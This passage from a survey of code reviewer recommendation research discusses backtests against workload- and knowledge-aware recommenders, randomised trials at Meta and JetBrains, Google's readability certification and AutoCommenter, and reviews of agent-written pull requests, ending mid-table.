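Another response is to ask developers how comfortable they would be reviewing particular changes. In *Is Historical Data an Appropriate Benchmark for Reviewer Recommendation Systems?*, Gauthier, Lamothe and colleagues (2021) asked this of members of the community that develops Gerrit, after running cHRev and a workload-aware recommender, WLRRec, on 9,679 of its reviews. Of the assigned reviewers, 86% felt comfortable, as did 74% of those whom a test on past reviews would count as wrong recommendations.

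Most past assignments were therefore reasonable, and so were most of the suggestions counted as mistakes. If these percentages apply to a recommender whose first suggestion matches the past assignment half the time, about 80% of the people it suggests would feel comfortable with the review. Raising its accuracy to 60% would raise that share to only about 81%. Researchers can report a large improvement in accuracy that makes almost no difference to whether the suggested people feel able to do the review.

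The study shows that many people consider themselves suitable reviewers, but not that they would find the same faults. Reviewers can feel comfortable without being competent, because they can be unaware of what they don't know.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar among people with no record on the changed files. They contacted 500 developers whom CORAL had recommended and Microsoft's existing recommender had missed. Of the 287 who replied, 59% said they would review the pull request or comment on it, and another 8% wanted to know about it. One developer worked on a service that depended on the changed code and planned to ask to join such reviews. Working on dependent code gives people relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in a file's history.

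The developers were answering a researcher, so some may have replied positively out of politeness. In 91% of the negative replies that gave a reason, developers said the pull request was no longer relevant to them, mostly because they had changed teams or areas of work.

A suggestion is certainly wrong if the person has left the project. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2024), in *Characterizing the Prevalence, Distribution, and Duration of Stale Reviewer Recommendations*, tested five recommenders on three open-source projects and found that 12.6% of the suggestions that didn't match the actual reviewers were for people who had stopped contributing. One had been gone for 7.7 years. Excluding anyone who had been inactive for a set period cut such suggestions by 21% to 92%, depending on the settings, but it may also increase the remaining reviewers' workload.

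### Sharing out work and knowledge

If the aim is no longer to reproduce past choices, a recommender can try to improve on them. Microsoft's WhoDo tries to find an expert who has time. It scores people on how often they have changed or reviewed the files and their folders, dividing each count by the number of days since the last contact. Then it reduces the total according to the person's open reviews:

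WhoDo score = expertise score ÷ *e*^(0.5 × open reviews)

The penalty grows quickly with the number of open reviews. If Ben has four, his expertise score must be more than seven times that of a colleague with none for the two to rank equally.

Sofia, by Mirsaeedi and Rigby, also tries to prevent knowledge from disappearing when people leave. If more than two developers know every changed file, it recommends an expert using cHRev. Otherwise it looks for someone who would learn from the review and is likely to stay:

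learning score = (1 − share of the changed files the person knows) × share of the past 12 months in which the person was active × person's share of the project's commits and reviews in that year

A person counts as knowing a file after editing or reviewing it once, and candidates must know at least one of the changed files. Suppose the change has four files. Ben knows them all, so he scores 0. Carla doesn't know 75% of them, worked on the project in all 12 months and did 5% of the work, so she scores 0.75 × 1 × 0.05, or 0.0375. Someone who also knows one file, but was active for three months and did 1% of the work, scores about 0.002. Sofia recommends Carla. SofiaWL, by Hajari and colleagues, works the same way but uses WhoDo instead of cHRev to find experts.

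Hajari and colleagues compared these programs by simulation on more than 80,000 past reviews from five projects. For each change, they randomly chose one of the actual reviewers, the same one for every program, and replaced that person with the program's first suggestion. The simulation then credited the new reviewer with knowing the files, which affected later recommendations.

They measured what share of the changed files the reviewers knew, how concentrated the reviewing work was, and how many files were known to at most one active developer. The table shows the average change from what actually happened. "Learning only" recommends the person who knows the fewest of the changed files, among those who know at least one.

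| Recommender | MRR | Files reviewers knew | Concentration of work | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cHRev | 0.51 | +11% | −2% | +2% |
| Learning only | 0.12 | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| WhoDo | 0.22 | +7% | −11% | +46% |
| Sofia | 0.45 | +7% | +1% | −29% |
| SofiaWL | 0.17 | +3% | −12% | −28% |

SofiaWL was the only program that spread the workload substantially more evenly and substantially reduced the number of files at risk without lowering reviewers' familiarity with the files. In the Rust project, the busiest fifth of reviewers had done 84% of the reviews. Their share fell to 68% with SofiaWL and 59% with WhoDo. Yet SofiaWL had one of the lowest MRRs, so a researcher who relied on a backtest would have rejected it.

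Spreading reviews widely did not always protect knowledge. Recommending learners without considering their commitment increased the number of files at risk by 72%, because many of them soon left. WhoDo had the same problem to a lesser degree, because it favors people with few open reviews, who often contribute little.

The workload result for SofiaWL looks fragile, though, because it depends on treating files known to two or fewer people as needing a learner. The concentration of work fell by only 3% with a threshold of one and 2% with a threshold of three. Hajari and colleagues suggest that a threshold of two works best because SofiaWL then uses WhoDo more often. But SofiaWL should use WhoDo even more often with a threshold of one, and WhoDo alone reduced concentration by 11%.

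The simulation also assumes that the replacement accepts, finishes the review, learns every file in it and doesn't leave sooner because of the extra work. It doesn't estimate which comments the new reviewers would write or which faults they would miss. It measures expertise by file familiarity, so a rise of 3% would mean better reviews only if familiarity improves them, which is somewhat doubtful given the comment histories.

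### Sending risky changes to experts

A project may let Carla learn by reviewing a harmless change but want Ben to review a dangerous one. *Exploring the Notion of Risk in Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh, 2022) presents a recommender that makes this distinction. It estimates the probability that a change will introduce a bug from measures such as the change's size, using a model trained on bugs traced with SZZ. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the recommender uses cHRev to find an expert, and otherwise it uses Sofia.

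They ran simulations on three of the same projects and added a measure called the Changeset Safety Ratio:

safety ratio = sum over all changes of (1 − probability of a bug) × highest cHRev score among the reviewers

On average, their recommender raised this ratio by 80% compared with the actual assignments. It increased the share of files that reviewers knew by 12% and reduced files at risk by 19%, while the ten busiest reviewers' workload rose by less than 1%.

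Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a reviewer in the simulation has no effect on bugs, so the result doesn't mean that the code became 80% safer. They assume that an expert would reduce the risk, and they measure expertise with cHRev's formula. A program that uses cHRev is therefore likely to do well on the measure, and cHRev alone raised the ratio by 75% to 104%. Sofia, which doesn't predict bugs, raised it by 55% to 97%.

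Another problem is that the formula multiplies expertise by the probability that a change is *safe*, so the ratio is higher when the more expert reviewer gets the safer change, although the recommender is meant to give that reviewer the riskier one. Suppose one change has a 90% chance of introducing a bug and another has a 10% chance. Ben's cHRev score is 2 for both changes and Carla's is 1. Giving Ben the risky change and Carla the safe one produces a ratio of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.1. Swapping them produces 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 1.9.

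The model that predicts which changes are risky also typically did no better than guessing on Rust. Its median balanced accuracy there was 50%, the score that guessing would get, compared with 76% for Roslyn and 97.5% for Kubernetes. Sending risky changes to experts can't help much if the model can't identify them. It is still plausible that, as Kazemi and colleagues say, experts can't review every risky change and also leave enough reviews for others to learn from. But their simulation can't show how many bugs each arrangement would let through.

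### Recommenders from 2024 to 2026

Most newer recommenders use more information about the change and the candidates, but researchers often still test them by how well they predict who reviewed past changes. *Code context-based reviewer recommendation* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports top-1 accuracy of 60% for Android, 55% for OpenStack, 51% for Qt and 45% for LibreOffice. These results are 14 to 31 points higher than RevFinder's on the same projects a decade earlier. The new model is clearly better at predicting who reviewed a change, but this test doesn't show whether it suggests better reviewers.

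RevFinder used only file paths, whereas language models can read a description of a change and a summary of each candidate's work. *Unity Is Strength* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes CoRe, in which several language-model agents plan the search, weigh different factors and agree on a recommendation. CoRe was more accurate than earlier methods on four widely used projects, and the researchers say its choices are also easier to interpret. A reason such as "Carla rewrote the text-message reminders in May" could help a change's author, if it is true and led to the choice.

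A successor, CoReBM, also tries to counter unfairness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, collected 50 months of history from four large open-source projects and inferred the developers' gender and ethnicity. The agents use these attributes when choosing reviewers, and CoReBM was more accurate and fairer than earlier methods. Many companies would hesitate to give a program guesses about their employees' ethnicity, even to improve fairness.

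Backtests on public projects have an additional weakness for language models. A model may have memorized who did the project's old reviews from its training data, which would raise its score without helping it recommend reviewers for new changes. Testing it only on reviews from after its training ended would avoid this. The vision for future review systems in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) includes another, untested tool that would consult reviewers' profiles and workloads.

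Meta has changed the answer key itself. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, describe a recommender for the changes most likely to cause an incident. Engineers had complained that the existing program, which learned to predict who would act on a change, often missed the best person for risky ones. The new program learns to predict a weighted score instead:

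| What the score rewards | Weight |
|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the author's changes | 35% |
| Having written or reviewed changes to the relevant files | 25% |
| Commenting on relevant changes | 15% |
| Exchanging comments with the author | 10% |
| Reviewing or accepting changes with the author | 10% |
| How recent this contact was | 5% |

This separates a colleague who engages with the code from one who only clicks "accept". But it replaces the authors' past choices with Meta's opinion of what makes a good reviewer, and the weights are open to question. More than half of the score comes from contact with the author and a quarter from experience with the files, yet in the Nova project, comments were slightly less useful when the author and reviewer had often worked together.

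Paraspatki and colleagues still tested the new program on past reviews, to check that it was no worse than the old one at finding people who would respond. Its first suggestion was someone who had acted on the change in 44.4% of cases, compared with 41.3% for the old program. They considered this good enough to try the new program on live reviews, where they could observe what the suggested people did.

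## Reviewer recommendation in use: field studies and randomised trials

A program that accurately predicts past reviewers doesn't help Ana much if she already knows whom to ask. In *Does reviewer recommendation help developers?*, Kovalenko, Tintarev and colleagues were the first to evaluate a recommender while developers were using it. They worked with JetBrains, a programming-tools company with more than 700 employees, and then with Microsoft.

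### A change of formula at JetBrains

Upsource, the review tool at JetBrains, shows a change's author up to three suggested reviewers. The author can add one with a click or search for someone else. At first, the tool ranked people by how recently they had edited or reviewed the changed files. After a year and a half, its developers replaced the formula because users complained about irrelevant names. The new formula also considered the size of each contribution, gave more credit for writing code than for reviewing it, and more often suggested nobody.

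The switch created a natural experiment, an unplanned change that researchers can study much like a planned experiment. Kovalenko and colleagues calculated which reviewers each formula would have suggested in more than 21,000 reviews over two and a half years. If authors were following the suggestions, each formula should have matched their choices better while the tool was showing its suggestions.

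They explain the logic with coin tosses. Suppose Ana picks Ben or Carla as reviewer by tossing a coin, and a program does the same without showing her its pick. Their picks match half the time. If Ana can see the program's pick and sometimes accepts it, their picks match more often, although the program is no better at identifying experts.

The table shows each formula's precision. A list that includes the chosen reviewer scores 1 divided by the number of names on it, and any other list scores 0.

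| Formula | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.474 (in use) | 0.457 |
| New | 0.464 | 0.492 (in use) |

These differences are smaller than the normal variation from month to month, so Kovalenko and colleagues found no evidence that the suggestions had influenced anyone. But both differences are in the direction that influence would produce, and the new formula also gained on the old one in recall and mean reciprocal rank. The test also wasn't very sensitive, because on average half of the names that either formula suggested were on both lists. An author who followed the suggestions would often have picked the same person under either formula. The researchers acknowledge that there could be an effect too small to detect without a controlled experiment.

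### Relevant suggestions that few people needed

Four interviews at JetBrains suggested why any influence would be weak. Each developer there is responsible for a part of the codebase, and the interviewees usually knew whose part they were changing. Kovalenko and colleagues then surveyed the 62 developers of the product they had studied, and 16 answered. They also surveyed 2,500 developers at Microsoft, and 507 gave valid answers.

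| Survey answer | JetBrains | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Knew whom to ask before creating the review, in about 70% of cases or more | 100% | 92% |
| Found suggestions relevant more often than not | 69% | 56% |
| Found suggestions helpful more often than not | 25% | 46% |

Developers may disagree about whether recommendations help partly because they understand "help" differently. At JetBrains, 11 of the 16 respondents said the suggestions never helped them find a reviewer, while three said they always did. Several developers had already decided on a reviewer and clicked the suggested name to avoid searching for it. One said that Upsource "doesn't really help me to choose, but it helps me to click". Clicks on suggested names therefore overstate how often a recommender changes a developer's choice of reviewer.

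The irrelevant suggestions were often people who had moved to other work. Others had made a mass edit, such as replacing an outdated function throughout the codebase, so they had recently changed many files they hardly knew.

The surveys probably reached the people least likely to need a recommender. The Microsoft respondents approved at least three reviews a week and had spent an average of 2.25 years in their current team, which typically had about 12 members. In the JetBrains team, average tenure was five years. Even so, 273 of the Microsoft respondents described situations where they found it hard to choose a reviewer.

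| When choosing is hardest | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Changing code outside one's usual area | 34% |
| Code with an unclear owner | 17% |
| Old code, often with no active maintainer | 15% |
| Being new to the team or the code | 11% |
| Code that other people's code depends on | 8% |
| Code shared between teams | 8% |

In most of these situations, the author doesn't know the code either, and so doesn't know who the experts are. A recommender should be most useful to newcomers, in large organisations, and for changes that cross team boundaries. But some of the hard cases are also hard for software that relies on file histories. If everyone who worked on an old file has left, its history lists only people Ana can't ask for a review.

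Further evidence about newcomers is mixed. At JetBrains, both formulas matched the choices of newcomers better than those of long-serving developers, perhaps because newcomers followed the suggestions more often or worked on code with more obvious reviewers. In the surveys, how long people had been on their team was unrelated to how relevant or useful they found the suggestions.

Developers also wanted information that file histories don't contain. When asked what else they considered in choosing a reviewer, 34 of 270 Microsoft respondents mentioned thoroughness, usually judged from a colleague's past reviews. About a third of respondents to another question considered how busy a candidate was, and nearly half thought it irrelevant. Sending reviews to less busy people therefore means changing how authors choose reviewers.

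### Meta's trial of a more accurate recommender

At Meta, tens of thousands of developers work in offices around the world and often change code that belongs to other teams, so they have more need for reviewer suggestions. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports three randomised trials there in 2022 and 2023. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the recommender.

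Meta's old recommender gave a lot of weight to who had last edited the changed lines, and it often suggested people who had moved to other projects. Meta trained the new one to predict who would do a review, using eight measures of a candidate's past activity. The time a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes contributed most to the predictions (34%), followed by the number of reviews the candidate had been assigned (31%). Having written changes to the same files contributed only 5%. The predictions therefore depended mostly on working relationships and general reviewing activity.

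In spring 2022, Meta randomly assigned 82,000 changes to the old or the new program.

| Outcome | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion took part in the review | 43% | 53% |
| One of the first three took part | 59% | 73% |
| Changes where the author clicked a suggestion | 6,420 | 8,179 |

Better reviewer predictions did not significantly affect how long code changes spent in review or how long reviewers spent looking at them.

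The number of changes with a click rose by 27%, partly because the new program produced suggestions for more changes. Among changes that had suggestions, the share with a click was 19.6% with the new program and 16.8% with the old, a relative increase of 17%. Speed probably contributed too. The slowest tenth of the old program's lists took more than four seconds to appear, compared with 0.3 seconds for the new program's, so some authors may have typed a name before the old list appeared.

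### Sending reviews to less busy people

Meta next tried to spread reviews more evenly by dividing each candidate's score by *e*^(0.1 × workload), where workload was the time the person had spent on reviews in the past seven days. The modified program reordered only the top five names, because a similar program at Microsoft had drawn complaints from people who received requests from unrelated projects. In winter 2023, Meta randomly assigned 28,000 authors to see either the original order or the new one for all their changes.

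The team had already run a backtest on 1.2 million past reviews. Its predictions were very different from the results of the trial:

| Effect of the new order | Backtest | Live trial |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion took part in the review | −21 points | −5 points |
| One of the first three took part | −21 points | −5 points |
| Workload at first place on the list | −73% | −18% |
| Workload across the first three places | −41% | No significant change |

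*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* attributes the smaller effect on workload to how code authors used the list. When the first person listed had time but didn't know the code well enough, authors looked further down. They picked the first name for 20% of changes, down from 30%, while the total number of clicks did not change significantly.

This casts doubt on simulations such as those by Hajari and colleagues, in which every recommended replacement does the review. In practice, authors can ignore the suggestion and ask the usual expert, so a workload-aware recommender may protect experts from overload much less than a simulation predicts.

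The smaller loss of accuracy suggests that authors followed some of the new suggestions. In a backtest, the reviewers have already been chosen, so moving a less busy person to the top usually counts as a miss. If authors in the live trial had ignored the order of the list, accuracy should have fallen by roughly the same 21 points as in the backtest. It fell by only five, so many authors probably chose people whom the new order had moved up. This is stronger evidence of influence than the change of formula at JetBrains provided, although the backtest and the trial covered different code changes.

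Spreading the work did not make reviews significantly faster at Meta. *WhoDo* (Asthana, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) evaluated Microsoft's recommender of the same name on five code repositories. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports that review time there improved by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. One possible reason for the difference is that Microsoft's program assigned reviewers itself, while Meta's let code authors choose. At Ericsson, a similar program did reasonably well in a backtest, but after a manual check of 47 changes, the company concluded that it would reduce neither delays nor workload and decided not to introduce it.

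### Naming one person when a team is asked

Developers at Meta sometimes ask a whole team for a review, either because any member would do or because they don't know who on the team is suitable. Each member may then expect someone else to respond, a problem psychologists call the bystander effect.

In spring 2023, Meta ran a trial with 12,500 authors. For half of them, whenever they had requested a review only from a team, the reviewer recommender randomly chose one of its top three suggestions and requested a review from that person by name. This reduced the time in review by 11.6%. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time looking at each change, so there was no sign that they were rushing.

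One developer objected that named requests would take time away from other reviews. Meta checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant difference in how long those changes spent in review.

This was the only one of the three trials in which a recommender made reviews faster, and it did so where authors had not chosen a person themselves. But the trial compared naming someone with naming nobody, so it can't show how much the choice of person mattered. Naming a random team member might have produced the same gain.

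### Letting reviewers choose their own changes

Kucera and colleagues linked group review requests, in which the group chooses the reviewer, to fewer regressions at Mozilla. About a third of the Firefox changes in their study began with group requests only, and 63% with individual requests only. Firefox organises its groups by function or by part of the code, so an author can reach people who work on the relevant code without knowing their names. Automatic rules also send requests to groups, for example when a change touches a certain folder. Senior developers said these rules help newcomers get a review.

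Kucera and colleagues think this choice may explain the difference in regressions, since members can judge for themselves whether they have the knowledge and time. The amount of discussion, the automatic rules, and the author's record and affiliation did not account for the difference.

If they are right, a generalist reviewer could be safer in a group that lets people leave unfamiliar changes to someone else. But the researchers reached this explanation only by eliminating others, and they could not rule out that teams that rarely use group requests make changes that cause more regressions anyway.

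If the best reviewers are the ones who volunteer, as the Mozilla result may suggest, Meta's policy of naming one person could discourage them. Meta's trial measured review speed but not later bugs, so it can't show whether the faster reviews missed more bugs. At Mozilla, group requests were not noticeably slower than individual ones, but authors there chose which kind to use, whereas Meta decided at random who would get a named reviewer.

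GitHub projects can also name reviewers in advance in a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for particular files and makes GitHub request their reviews automatically. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025) studied these files in *Automated Code Review Assignments*. About 7% of the 10,000 most popular projects had one. In a sample of 222 of those projects, listed owners reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of pull requests. Many pull requests touched no file with a listed owner, but even among those that touched one, an owner merged only about a fifth.

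Of the individuals listed as owners, 79% were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. A few projects with very long lists may dominate this figure, since the median project named only one person and the average was 16. Still, a project can make someone responsible for a file even if they have little recorded experience of it.

### Whether better suggestions lead to better comments

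None of the studies described so far measured whether a recommender leads to more useful comments. Paraspatki and colleagues report two later trials at Meta that came closer. These covered the changes that a language model rated most likely to cause an incident.

One trial included 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, the program added a recommended reviewer, and authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason.

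| Outcome | Relative effect of the extra reviewer and warning |
|---|---|
| Comments | +6% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
| Versions of the change | +5% |
| Abandoned changes | +13% |
| Changes whose final version was below the risk threshold | +10% |
| Time from publication to merging | +0.45% |

The increases in comments and revisions are consistent with the extra reviewers helping but don't establish it, because nobody rated the comments and the warning alone could have led authors to revise their code. The lower risk scores are also hard to interpret, because authors could avoid the extra approval by getting the score below the threshold. Some may have revised their code in ways that lowered the score without making the code safer.

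The other trial was a better test of the choice of reviewer because only the recommender differed. All 5,372 changes were from the riskiest 2.5% and had the extra reviewer and the warning. The reviewers suggested by the new program commented 10% more and accepted 8% more changes than those suggested by the old one. However, the total numbers of comments, long comments and versions did not differ significantly, and neither did the final risk scores.

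The new program therefore found people who were more willing to take part, but there is no clear sign that they improved the reviews. The trial lasted only two weeks, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether reviewers prevented more defects, and they plan to study longer-term outcomes. Meta could count the incidents that each group's changes later caused. Because Meta assigned the recommenders at random, this comparison would avoid the main problem with bug histories, which is that experts tend to get the riskiest changes. Incidents are probably so rare that the comparison would need far more than 5,372 changes.

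## Google's readability certification: expertise in a language rather than a file

The recommenders described so far mostly select people who know the changed files or have worked with the author. Google also uses a credential that depends on neither. An engineer who earns *readability* in Python can approve the Python in any team's changes, including in files they have never opened. The credential formally recognizes one kind of expertise that a generalist reviewer can bring to unfamiliar code.

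### Three approvals for one change

Google explains its rules in the code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, a book by its own engineers. A change needs three approvals:

- Another engineer agrees that the code is understandable and does what the author claims. Google calls this an LGTM, for "looks good to me".
- An owner of the directory agrees that the change belongs there. Owners ask, for example, whether the code will be easy to maintain and whether their team has the expertise to do it.
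- Someone with readability in the language agrees that the code follows Google's style and best practices.

An author who owns the directory automatically provides the owner's approval, and an author who has readability in the language automatically provides the readability approval. Greiler writes in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* that Google requires these approvals across the company, while Microsoft has no such company-wide requirements.

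Suppose the library used Google's rules when Ana changed its Python reminder file. The table shows three ways she could get her approvals.

| Situation | Correctness | Directory | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben owns the directory and has readability | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Ben owns the directory but lacks readability | Carla | Ben | Elif, from another team |
| Ana owns the directory and has readability | Carla | Ana | Ana |

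One person usually fills all three roles, as Ben does in the first row. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied about 9 million changes at Google and found that fewer than 25% had more than one reviewer.

When a change needs approval from several people, the author usually gets the LGTM first. The owner can then consider whether the change suits the directory without checking every line. This saves time, but it could let Ana's time-zone mistake through, because Ben knows that branches store dates in local time, but in the second row Carla is responsible for checking that the code is correct.

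In the third row, Carla is the only reviewer, and she can be any engineer, even one who knows nothing about reminders. Google therefore requires a credential for the language and directory approvals but not for the correctness approval. An owner is always involved, but the owner may be the author, and each team decides how widely to grant ownership.

### How engineers earn readability

In Google's early days, Craig Silverstein, one of its first employees, sat down with every new hire and went through their first major change line by line. Chen and Barolak's *Knowledge Sharing*, another chapter of the book, describes the programme that grew out of these sessions. Engineers send their changes to a central group of readability reviewers, who comment on the use of the language, the structure of the code, the choice of libraries, documentation and tests. Engineers receive fewer comments as they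 learn, and eventually they graduate. How long this takes depends on how much good code they submit in that language.

Around 2019, about 20% of Google's engineers were taking part in the readability process at any time, as authors or reviewers. The readability reviewers, all volunteers, made up 1% to 2% of engineers. Certification is optional. A former readability reviewer estimates in Modern Descartes' *Readability* (2023) that a third to a half of Google's staff had it in their main language.

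### Review speed and tenure

Sadowski and colleagues found that the median review at Google took less than four hours, even with three approvals. Earlier research found medians of 15 to 20 hours for Chrome OS and for projects at AMD and Microsoft. Google's changes were also small, with a median of 24 modified lines, and usually had one reviewer. The certification rule evidently doesn't prevent fast reviews, though they might be faster without it.

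Developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as others. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask fewer questions as familiarity with the codebase grows. Certification could also explain part of the difference, because new engineers are more likely to be in the certification programme, where reviewers comment to teach. Reviewers may also trust senior colleagues more.

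The number of different files that engineers had edited or reviewed naturally rose with tenure. But it was also clearly larger than the number they had edited, because reviewing exposed them to code they had never changed. At Microsoft, reviewers who had already reviewed a file a few times made much more useful comments on it.

### Google's own study of the programme

By the late 2010s, automatic tools could format code and catch common mistakes, and some engineers considered certification an outdated hazing ritual. The teams responsible for C++ and Java asked Google's productivity researchers whether it was still worth the time. Jaspan reports in *Measuring Engineering Productivity* that the teams promised to end the process if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits or the benefits were negligible.

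The researchers combined tool logs, a quarterly survey of engineers and a survey of people who had just finished the programme. They concluded that the programme was worthwhile, and the language teams kept it but made it faster and more transparent. The table separates what Google measured from what it believes.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Changes by certified authors take less time to review and submit | Tool logs |
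| Certified engineers are more satisfied with the quality of their code | Survey answers |
| Most people who finish the programme find it worthwhile and learn from it | Survey answers from graduates only |
| Consistent code makes it easier to change teams or review another team's work | Google's judgement |
| Better code repays the extra review time over years or decades | Google's judgement |

Jaspan acknowledges that the survey of graduates left out everyone who gave up, and that people who have just succeeded may feel particularly positive. The researchers also chose not to measure code quality directly because they considered the available measures too poor. That was probably better than using a misleading number, but it means the evidence for the main promised benefit is engineers' opinions of their own work.

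The result on speed is firmer. The analysis accounted for how long authors had worked at Google and the extra rounds of review that uncertified authors need. However, people who seek certification may already write clearer code, and reviewers may read a certified author's changes less carefully. Chen and Barolak call the difference statistically significant but don't give its size, so outsiders can't compare it with the time readability reviewers spend.

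Chen and Barolak also conclude that the programme has a net positive effect on engineering speed. A comparison between certified and uncertified authors can't establish that, because both groups work under the same rule. Google could have tested the effect by suspending the requirement for randomly chosen teams. Jaspan and Green (2024) write in *Measuring Developer Productivity* that the study was meant to inform a decision to modify or eliminate the process. Such a trial would have informed that decision more directly.

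Google compared certified and uncertified authors, but it did not report whether certified reviewers write more useful comments or catch more faults than other reviewers. Its many languages and formal records would make it a good place to find out.

### Delay, gatekeeping and nit-picking

The rule causes the most trouble for teams without enough certified members. In HackerOne's *Getting the Certification to Review Code at Google*, an engineer recalls working on a team with no reviewer certified in JavaScript. Such a team needs an outsider's approval to release JavaScript. Google admits to these delays but accepts them because its code may last for decades. It exempts code with a short expected life, such as experiments.

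Critics also object to the power certification gives individual reviewers. The former readability reviewer once submitted a small improvement to an intern's research code, and the assigned reviewer criticised the entire file. The former reviewer estimated that this cost Google about $5,000 in lost work and set back certification by five to ten changes. Chen and Barolak reply that reviewers should act as mentors rather than gatekeepers and cite the reasoning behind a rule so that authors can question it. This guidance is sensible, but authors would still need the reviewer's approval.

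Credentials can also affect who gets to review. In *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2023) found that the median woman working as a full-time software engineer at Google completed 162 reviews in 2019, compared with 215 for the median man. The gap shrank from 25% to 16.8% after adjusting for factors such as seniority, role and team. They attribute the gap partly to differences in how engineers receive or earn reviewer credentials, including ownership, and partly to code authors' preference for male reviewers, which a reviewer recommender amplified. If reviewing helps people learn a codebase, women at Google had fewer chances to learn that way.

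A third complaint is that certified reviewers care more about style than substance. The former reviewer confirms that some took pride in doing by hand the work of a linter, a program that automatically checks code against fixed rules. In response, Google automates such checks so that readability reviewers can concentrate on whether an outsider would understand the code.

The former reviewer thinks the programme helped many engineers but advises other companies not to copy it. The reviewer instead suggests keeping the standard and the mentoring but letting changes through without a certified approval. Engineers would have a different incentive to take part, such as needing certification for promotion to a senior position.

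### What a reviewer can carry to unfamiliar code

Readability reviewers are often generalists in the sense used here, since they review changes from all over the company. At first, the former reviewer needed well over an hour for each change, or about a minute per line. The code came from unfamiliar projects with their own conventions, and a local maintainer had usually already brought it to an acceptable standard, so the reviewer found it hard to add anything useful.

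Several months later, the same person was working about ten times as fast and could often understand the purpose of a change within minutes. The comments covered architecture and the choice of libraries as well as style. This suggests reading unfamiliar code is a skill that improves with practice, apart from knowledge of any one file. But this is one person's recollection, and it concerns speed rather than the number of faults found.

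A reviewer who doesn't already know a file is more likely to notice where its code will confuse later readers. Google tells authors to treat every question about how their code works as valid, because later readers are likely to have the same question. The Microsoft developers who rated review comments tended to consider such questions not useful. Both views make sense, because a question may not improve the current change but still show that the next person to edit the file will struggle.

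Google's rules therefore apply a reviewer's knowledge of a language across the codebase, but knowledge of a directory only within that directory. Elif can tell Ana that her date comparison is unusual Python but can't approve the change on behalf of the directory's owners. This division seems reasonable, though Google hasn't shown by experiment that it catches more faults than other arrangements.

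### Automating the language check

If language expertise consists partly of written rules, software can learn to apply them. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* describes AutoCommenter, a language model that Google trained to do this. Its training data was about 800,000 examples from reviews in which a person's comment on the code linked to a best-practice document. Given a file, the model predicts where the code breaks a rule and which document to link to.

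Google began testing the tool with about 3,000 volunteers in July 2022. Only 54% of the comments that received feedback got a positive response. Some comments were correct but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. Others cited a Python rule that had changed since the reviews in the training data. The developers stopped the tool from citing 22 unhelpful documents and improved its summaries of others, which helped raise the positive share to 80%.

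In July 2023, Google gave AutoCommenter to about half of its developers, chosen at random. The tool had no significant effect on how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them or how many rounds of comments they needed, but developers who had it wrote code slightly faster, perhaps because they looked up documentation less often. A large reduction in review time was unlikely, since in earlier tests the tool had commented on only about 4% of changed files. Google released it to everyone that October.

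Authors fixed the problem after roughly 40% of the tool's comments. Of the human comments that linked to a best practice, 68% linked to a document the tool had also cited at some point, though it could not necessarily have written those comments itself. Eighty-five documents accounted for 90% of the tool's comments but only 35% of the human ones. Still, ordinary linters could not check 33 of the 50 rules it cited most often, so it automated some checks that had previously needed a person.

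AutoCommenter's model could read only about 200 lines at a time, but newer models can read far more. Google has also started to offer automated review to other developers. InfoQ's *Google Launches Automated Review Feature in Gemini CLI Conductor* (2026) describes a feature that checks AI-written code for quality and adherence to guidelines. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) describes a system meant to help Linux maintainers catch bugs, which goes well beyond checking language rules.

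In April 2026, Google said that AI generated about 75% of its new code and engineers then reviewed it, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Language checks are still useful for such code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that model-written code was about as readable overall as human code but had different kinds of problems. A checker trained on people's habits, as AutoCommenter was, might miss some of these problems.

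Google doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it still requires readability approval for every change. The closest recent statement, from Google Cloud, describes a team that stopped nit-picking the style of disposable agent-written code and focused on architecture instead. The team relies on linters and mandatory tests for basic checks. This resembles Google's older exemption for short-lived code, so it doesn't show that the company has relaxed its standards for code it intends to keep.

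Automation also doesn't necessarily relieve the people who still have to judge correctness and design. In the company survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. Developers with the most to review may have been the most likely to use AI, which could have masked a benefit, but Google's randomised trial of AutoCommenter also found no time saving.

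## Agent-written changes: who reviews them and what the reviewers know

Most research on reviewer expertise starts from records left by people who read a change, but most agent-written changes on GitHub have no such record. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked up who had reviewed 33,596 agent-written changes in projects with at least 100 stars, and compared them with human-written changes from the same projects where they had them. The table gives shares of all changes, recalculated from the paper's counts because the printed percentages don't add up.

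| Who left a review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both kinds | Human-written, projects with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
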